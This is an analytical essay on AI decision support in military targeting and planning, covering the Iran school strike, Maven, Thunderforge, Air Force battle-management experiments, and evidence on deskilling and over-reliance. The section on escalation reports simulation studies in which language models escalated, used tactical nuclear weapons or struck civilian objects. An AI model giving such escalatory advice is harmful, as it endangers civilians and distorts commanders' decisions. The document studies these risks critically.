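Former military officials had earlier blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they said these analysts had missed changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in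 Iranian business listings. This is a fair point about what software could do, but a weaker defence of the system Central Command had, which evidently did not prevent the strike by making such a search. His sources also spoke in March, months before Bloomberg reported what staff had expected of Maven.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it developed features for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it, according to The New Indian Express. A company can improve a product that was not to blame for an accident, so this does not contradict Palantir's statement. Maven's contract and training materials would be better evidence, because they should show whether anyone told staff that checking for old data was their job.

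David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is consistent with the charge of over-reliance, since people can rely too much on software only if they are the ones deciding, and Bloomberg also describes a human decision. His remark is relevant to who should answer for the strike, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the error.

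The sharper conflict is between Bloomberg's sources and CNN's. Staff who thought Maven had checked the data were mistaken about the risk, while commanders who dismissed warnings about old data knew of the risk and accepted it. Better training on Maven might have helped the staff but would have done little to change the commanders' decision. Both accounts could be true if senior officers waived the warnings for the list as a whole and reviewers below them trusted each entry. The unpublished report may identify who saw which warning.

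Without Maven, the old record would still have been wrong. But a staff working by hand might not have assembled more than 1,000 targets in time, and a shorter first-day list might not have included a building recorded as a minor IRGC facility. Or planners might have used the same old lists and checked them even less. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which would have happened.

### Checks that needed no AI

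Several ordinary checks could have exposed the error before the strike.

| Check | What it could have revealed | What reports say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 2019 note into the target database | That the site had changed | Nobody updated the database |
| Comparing older and newer satellite images | The wall, entrances and play area | Unclear whether reviewers compared them |
| Searching the internet for the site | A school at that location | Analysts missed the information or did not record it |
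| Re-vetting every record flagged as old | That the military label was out of date | Commanders bypassed the warnings |
| Review by the civilian-harm team | Signs of civilian use | No member saw the site |

The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that working from outdated imagery is common, but that the first image is only the start of the checking. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

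The limited time made these checks harder but probably not impossible. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 21 analysts about three eight-hour days, and an internet search alone would take much less time. Finding the analysts may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Even without extra staff, commanders could have left the school off the first day's list until someone had looked at it again, because it was a fixed site chosen in advance.

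Outdated records can lead to this kind of error even without modern AI. Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school* describes a case from 1999. The CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many other targets on the 2026 list had records as wrong as the school's. Reporters and investigators traced this error because more than 100 children died. If a missile had hit an empty warehouse that the IRGC had abandoned years earlier, the strike would probably have counted in the campaign's total as another target destroyed.

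## Planning, and who makes the decision

A target list is only one part of a plan. Before an operation, a staff must also work out what the force is trying to achieve, which units will do what, and how to respond when the enemy reacts. Armies divide this work into set steps, and companies now offer software for most of them.

### From an order to a plan

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to stop an enemy column from crossing a river before Friday. The brigade's staff starts with mission analysis, working out which tasks the order implies, what forces and time are available, and what it doesn't know. Where a fact is missing, the staff writes down an assumption, for instance that the northern bridge can bear a tank, and carries on. A language model can shorten the analysis by summarising the order and the intelligence reports and drafting a list of tasks.

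The staff then develops courses of action, each a complete option that sets out who does what, where and when. One option might be to defend the near bank, and another to destroy the bridges and keep most of the brigade in reserve. The staff tests each option in a wargame, with one officer playing the enemy while the others talk through every move and the likely reply. Software can draft the options and run them through a simulation many times.

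Officers next compare the options on criteria such as speed, risk to troops and harm to civilians, and recommend one. The commander accepts it, changes it or asks for something else. The staff then writes the orders, which a language model can also draft.

Early mistakes affect every later step. If an assessment wrongly rates the northern bridge as strong enough for tanks, every option that sends tanks over it will fail, and a simulation that uses the same rating won't reveal the problem.

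The Pentagon's Thunderforge programme is meant to cover much of this process. It is supposed to draft plans and orders and wargame courses of action automatically, according to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the defence company Anduril would supply a software platform and Microsoft a language model, and that the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get the system first.

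In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Scale AI's Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They say software agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions.

The main published result for Thunderforge is a 36 per cent improvement in planning speed. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored advertisement for an e-book, promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. A news summary, *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), reports more narrowly that "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

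Mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes 30 hours of a 100-hour process, doing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by about 11 per cent. Neither account names the research organisation, so outsiders can't check how it judged quality.

### The Air Force's experiments

More public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, which is the direction of aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight, where a plan takes minutes to make. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop. In each of the 2025 experiments, called DASH, software teams spent two weeks building tools for one kind of decision while military crews tested them on simulated problems. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools for three kinds of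 decision.

| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported number of options | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend possible actions | 7 times faster | 3 times as many valid solutions | Similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute, against 19 for people | No figure | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
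| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one (one officer's account) | No figure | No figure |

In DASH 1, a crew of US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The crew might have done better the second time anyway, because it had just practised. Having half the crews use the AI first would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of practice.

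Two officers gave different figures for DASH 2. The figures in the table come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments and spoke to DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). But Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team, told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software took about 8 seconds and people 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times faster. He also said that the software produced ten options and people three, which is about three times as many rather than thirty. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. Claude's 8 seconds also leaves out the time a person needs to check the options, some of which he said were not viable.

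*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), the Air Force's own account of DASH 3, reports that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's options were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of those that people produced. The second figure probably understates how well battle managers normally perform. Ohlund attributed some of the gap to the test conditions in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, which they often forgot or misremembered.

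The company with the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Nobody did the equivalent for the human planners, and a staff at war may not have time to do it for a machine. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against the 48 per cent for the human planners as a group. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

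The DASH 3 figures compare people with machines, but they don't show how well people did when using the machines. An officer might have improved the tool's options, approved the invalid ones or spoiled some good ones. DASH 2's final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), but the main results the department published were again about the software's recommendations. Without scores for people alone, the software alone and people using the software, nobody can apply the tests of joint accuracy described earlier.

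The Air Force measured its own programme in DASH 2, where the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected the data on operators' performance and workload. The laboratory has the expertise for this, but the announcements call the results "initial" and do not explain who judged whether an option was valid, or how. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that gave crews and developers measurements for each trial in the July 2026 DASH experiment, but reports no speeds or error rates.

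The clearest figure for MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team could finish five or six tasks with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His team had gained a week's experience by then, and the developers had spent the week changing the tools in response to the crews' comments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

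Error rates will matter more as the Air Force links more tools. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how, in MASH, one tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added supporting forces. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and nobody catches the errors, about 91 per cent of the results will be correct. With 13 tools in sequence, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. Both figures assume that the errors are independent and that no tool corrects an earlier one's mistake.

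### What a first draft does to a staff

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her team a good starting point. Starting from a draft saves work, but changing a few lines is easier than starting again with a different idea, so a team may anchor on the software's draft much as people anchor on their own first estimates.

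The Air Force's published results don't include a test for anchoring, which would compare plans that began with a machine's draft with plans that people wrote from scratch. The closest evidence comes from civilian writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media was good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way. The effect could be smaller for officers writing a plan, because they have training and colleagues to argue with.

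The Air Force experiments mostly suggest that a draft widens the range of options people consider, though it could also narrow it. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. DASH 2 led him to consider satellites, which wouldn't put a crew in danger. A tool with information on every service's equipment can suggest options that an officer from one service would miss.

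But many options on a long list may be similar. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and many could be the same idea with a different aircraft. A crew with an hour to read them all would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice it will look at only the first few. The tools ranked the options based on the commander's intent, and that ranking determines which ones the crew considers.

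Users may also not know that their work resembles other people's. Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Compared with stories written without this help, readers rated these stories as more creative, but they were also more similar to each other. A staff might likewise find a suggested plan original without knowing that other staffs had received much the same one.

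Hidden assumptions are the most direct danger to a plan. Claude's example from DASH 2 was a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which can blind the sensor. The unstated assumption was that the sky would be clear. In the river example, a human staff would have listed "the northern bridge can carry tanks" as an assumption for someone to check. A fluent draft might omit that assumption and state only that the tanks will cross at four in the morning.

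The DASH 2 error shows that this happens and that experienced people can spot it, but not how many such errors they miss. Running thousands of simulations would help only with assumptions that the simulation can vary. DASH 3's simulation did not fully include weather, so people had to announce its effects. A tool tested only in that simulation would have been unlikely to reveal that a plan depended on clear skies.

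### Advice from models that escalate

Several studies have used language models as players in simulated conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five models run imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, and in nearly every game at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons.

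Drinkall studied targeting by three publicly available models in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These results don't predict what a commander would do with a model's advice, because the only people in the simulations were Lamparth's experts. Drinkall also tested unmodified models, which have since been superseded, and does not claim that military versions would behave the same way. The studies do suggest that a headquarters could change the tone of its first drafts by changing model supplier, and that the later phases of a drafted plan need checking as closely as the opening.

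If a model proposed a strike on a hospital, the planning staff would probably delete it. A general bias towards force is harder to notice, because each option may look reasonable by itself. If a model offers three options that all escalate, a cautious commander who picks the mildest still escalates. To avoid escalating, she would have to ask for an option that wasn't on the list.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

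The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority usually belongs to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior tries to learn how good the available options are and succeeds with probability E. A subordinate tries too and succeeds with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the option she prefers. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, since a blind choice could be disastrous and their aims are similar enough for his choice to suit her fairly well. So the subordinate effectively decides with probability

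(1 − E) × e.

Suppose a commander has time to study half of her decisions properly, and her staff understands 90 per cent of them. The staff then has real authority over the decisions that it understands and she has not studied, which make up 45 per cent of the total. If software multiplies the number of decisions by five and she still studies the same number, she studies only one in ten, and the staff's share rises to 81 per cent, although she still signs every order.

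When military leaders promise that people will stay in charge, they are usually talking about formal authority. Major General John Cogbill said in May 2026 that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility" (DVIDS, *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, 2026). Thunderforge and the Air Force tools are consistent with that promise, because a person still chooses, but they can shift much of the real authority. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and that the manager's job is to "prepare the information and package the options for the general". He wants computers to do this work and present a "menu of decisions" to the right commander.

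Whoever chooses the options the general sees has considerable power over the decision. If the battle manager studies the options before passing them on, she has some of that power. If she forwards the top three because she has five more tasks waiting, the power lies with the people who chose the software's data and set its ranking criteria, and who may not have known about this operation. The general could regain some control by asking which options the software left out and why, but only if someone on the staff can answer.

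### Expecting to be overruled

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people may also learn less when someone else is likely to decide. The subordinate's work affects the outcome only when the superior hasn't found her own answer, so his gain from studying the options is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that she finds one.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI gets the final say. In the model, the AI's choices match the organisation's aims more closely than the person's do, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to gather information.

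A simple example, not from their paper, shows how large the effect could be. An analyst working alone solves 90 per cent of cases. The organisation then buys software and follows it whenever it has a solution. In this example, the software's solutions are always right, and the analyst's effort falls in proportion to the share of cases left to her.

| Cases the software solves | Analyst's success rate on the rest | Cases solved in total | Total if her effort had not fallen |
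|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 73% | 95% |
| 70% | 27% | 78% | 97% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% | 99% |

Software that solves half or even 70 per cent of cases leaves the organisation worse off than it was with the analyst alone. The software has to be very good before the organisation gains anything, and even then the gain is much smaller than one would expect from testing the software.

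For this reason, Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that needs a person's effort may do better by leaving the final decision to that person. It may even choose to spend less on making the AI reliable. Both choices would make little sense if only the accuracy of each decision mattered.

Even when a decision-support system leaves the decision to people, it may weaken a battle manager's motivation to do her own research. Her recommendation goes to a superior, who may also see the software's ranking. If superiors side with the software whenever it disagrees with her, or if she expects blame for an override that goes wrong, she will learn that her research rarely changes anything. The size of this effect is uncertain, because soldiers have other reasons to study a problem carefully, including the lives of people they know. Armies could estimate it by recording how many sources officers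 consult before and after they start using a tool.

### Decisions moving up or down

Software affects which people have real authority, as well as whether a person or a machine has it. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) treats a hierarchy as a way of using knowledge economically. People at the bottom learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones up to specialists. Teaching everyone to solve everything would cost too much, but so would referring every problem to an expert. The best division of work between levels depends on the cost of acquiring knowledge and the cost of communicating.

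If ten junior officers each face ten problems a day, solve eight themselves and pass two to a superior, the superior receives 20 problems a day. At 30 minutes each, these take ten hours.

If the juniors get a tool that helps them solve problems, more decisions move down to them. Each junior now passes up only one problem a day, so the superior can supervise twenty juniors instead of ten, and the juniors make 90 per cent of the decisions. If the tool instead carries information upward, more decisions move up to the superior. She can see each junior's situation on a screen and needs only 15 minutes per problem, so she can handle four problems a day from each of the ten juniors. The juniors then need to solve only six each, and the army can save on their training.

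Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction on American and European firms in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Workers and plant managers had more autonomy in firms whose software gave them better information, and less in firms whose networks made communication easier. Both results fit the theory, but the firms chose their own technology, so it may not have caused the differences in autonomy.

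The theory is directly relevant to mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. In the river example, the brigade commander would order a company to hold the northern bank until dawn and let its captain decide where to place his troops. Armies value this practice because the captain can see the ground and can carry on if the enemy jams his radio.

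A planning tool on a captain's computer could support mission command. It might suggest positions he hadn't considered and show how long ammunition would last, so he wouldn't have to call headquarters. But a platform that shows a brigade commander every vehicle makes it easier for her to place the troops herself. Generals had begun to make such tactical decisions before modern AI. Peter Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who watched drone footage for two hours and then personally chose the size of bomb to drop on a compound.

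The same software can do both jobs, so its technical description doesn't show whether decisions will move up or down the hierarchy. In DASH 2, a sergeant learned about satellites he had never thought of using, which in Garicano's model would let him settle more problems himself. But he still had no authority to direct a satellite, because the rules reserve that decision for someone else. A force that wants mission command to benefit from these tools would also have to change its approval rules and accept that a captain will sometimes choose differently from the general watching him.

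Centralisation can be the right choice. A brigade commander may know that a second company is about to cross the captain's line of fire, and some actions, such as a cyber attack, can have effects far beyond one battlefield. But when communications fail, juniors who have been solving six problems in ten must suddenly solve all ten, without the experience they would have gained by handling more problems in quieter times.

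### Agreement between headquarters

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for what happens when a group's wish to agree overrides honest appraisal. Some security scholars fear that AI could produce a new version, even among people who have never met and are not seeking agreement. An intelligence agency, a military headquarters and a defence ministry could each consult the same model, receive similar recommendations and treat the similarity as confirmation.

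In the Minab case, several reviews failed, apparently because each group of reviewers started from the same outdated record. Staffs that use the same AI model could share flaws in reasoning as well as facts. Even with different intelligence, they might overlook the same option or make the same guess about how an enemy would respond. An enemy with access to a similar model could also use it to predict their plans.

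Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that convergence on a shared tool can do harm even when the tool is good. In their model, competing firms rank job applicants. An algorithm may be more accurate than any firm's own method, yet if all the firms adopt it, the overall quality of their hiring can fall because they lose the benefit of independent assessments. Military headquarters are supposed to cooperate, so the result doesn't transfer exactly, but they too would lose independent assessments if they all used the same tool.

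Asking a model to argue with itself may not produce serious disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate discussions among a team of players, the debates were shallow and unrealistically harmonious. Using different models might help more. The Air Force has built software that lets it swap one company's tool for another's, and it could use that software to show planners where two tools disagree. But Ohlund's stated aim is to let the government choose the best product for each function. If every headquarters chooses the same product, they will all get their advice from one source, despite the competition between suppliers.

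Human staffs also tend to produce similar plans, because officers attend the same colleges and learn the same doctrine. A tool trained on wider material could make their plans more varied. An army could test this by giving one problem to twenty staffs, half of them with the software, and measuring how much the plans in each half differ. A team playing the enemy could then try to predict the plans.

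Institutions have tried to create disagreement. In 1976 the US government brought in outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power. They broke the consensus, and the CIA revised its estimates. But later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated several Soviet capabilities.

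## Loss of skill, and ways to keep reliance accurate

People need to know how to plan if they are to challenge a machine's plan. They learn this by planning, and may lose the skill when software does most of the planning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem among people who supervised automated industrial plants and aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a job because they think people do it badly. They leave people the parts they couldn't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. When it fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running, but has spent months watching the machine instead of practising.

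Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they come to understand a complex process only by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this.

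Monitoring the machine is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. And if an organisation bought a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its staff can hardly check those decisions by working out the answers themselves.

An analyst who uses Maven still judges every yellow box the software draws, so she gets plenty of practice at that. She gets less practice at searching an unmarked image, which she must do when the software misses a launcher under a net or the enemy jams her connection to Maven. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

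### Endoscopists before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. The best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

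In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. A trial schedule determined the days on which it was switched on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before installation to 22.4 per cent of 648 after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 expert doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

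The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The drop was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so some of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

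On days with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was also below the original 28.4 per cent, though chance could explain that difference. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, as could a loss of skill for which the software only partly compensated. Budzyń and colleagues point out that such a loss would affect how doctors interpret randomised trials of such software. A trial comparing only the AI and non-AI days would show a gain of 2.9 points, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had any AI.

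The doctors may have searched less thoroughly. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, because they had an average of 27.6 years' experience and did nearly half their examinations in that period without AI. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Marcin Romańczyk said that his team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or carried out the examination differently, and had not established whether the drop was reversible. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change "skill reallocation", because the doctors might be giving more attention to other parts of the task. In a reply printed beside the letter, the Polish team describes the study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive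 result.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested for deskilling with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations over three periods: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

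| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better once it was removed than before they had used it. The experienced doctors didn't change detectably. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a growth were an estimated 7 per cent lower than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate was 31 per cent lower, which is outside that range.

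Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors searched less carefully because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect fades once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before it, so any adenomas they began to miss may have been mostly small.

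*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms saw no decline in unaided detection over three years. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed, but a detection rate that counts any adenoma, however small, would hide a fall in the detection of more serious growths.

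### Pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automated flight for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

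*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) found that handling suffers too. In the experiment, 126 airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Casner's team counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, so it could have missed a smaller loss of precision. Neither experiment isolates the effect of automation, because Casner's team had no comparison group of pilots who flew without it, and long-haul crews make fewer landings of any kind.

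The work of intelligence analysts and planners is closer to the pilots' navigation than to their handling of the controls. If the comparison holds, the skills most at risk in a headquarters are keeping track of a changing situation and noticing when a source has become unreliable.

People may not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. *Is AI ruining our skills* (Lenharo, 2026), by contrast, reports a US survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The pilots' misplaced confidence is a reason not to treat such surveys as measurements of skill.

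### Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced analyst who stops searching images by hand may recover the skill quickly, but a recruit who has only ever checked the boxes a computer draws on images never learned it. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation might not notice this lack of skill for years, until its older staff retired.

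The Norwegian trial offers limited reassurance, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* describes a closer test, an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. It reports that those who had AI generate their code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Developers who asked the AI follow-up questions and requested explanations did better than those who just took its code. The experiment covered a single task, so it can't show what happens over a whole apprenticeship.

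### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the argument to ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). In her account, moral judgement is partly a skill that people develop by making hard choices and living with the results. If soldiers hand such choices to machines, they may lose the ability to make them well, or never gain it. Vallor was writing mainly about autonomous weapons, but decision support could have a similar effect. An officer who receives an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation gets less practice at judging whether the target justifies that harm.

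The claim is plausible but largely untested. The experiment in which Australian cadets watched labelled video clips and faced moral choices with software measured the software's immediate effect on their decisions, not the effect of months of use on their judgement. A proper test would follow officers who use the software and officers who don't, then compare how they handle new dilemmas without it. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a good answer, which is harder than confirming an adenoma under a microscope.

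### Explanations and stated confidence

The most popular remedy for over-reliance is to have the system explain its recommendations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found one reason in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which online workers judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

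Explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from bad advice either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information made officers more willing to approve AI-sourced strikes, but the experiment couldn't show whether those strikes should have been approved.

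Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online participants to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. For a proposed target, the date of the latest photograph might be more useful than a fluent paragraph on why the building is military, because a reviewer can see in a second that the photograph is seven years old. Even short explanations take time to read, and ten extra seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to nearly three hours.

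A confidence score is quick to read. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped online participants judge when to trust a model, but did not by themselves improve the final decisions. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. People without that knowledge would have to pass doubtful cases to someone who has it.

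The score must also be accurate. Of the cases a system marks as 80 per cent certain, about 80 per cent should turn out to be right. Checking this requires a record of outcomes, and a model that passes the check on desert footage may fail it in snow. With language models, the wording matters as well. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on medical questions with 404 members of the public. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less likely to agree with its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

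### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Online participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Some had to give their own answer first, others had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants least liked the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

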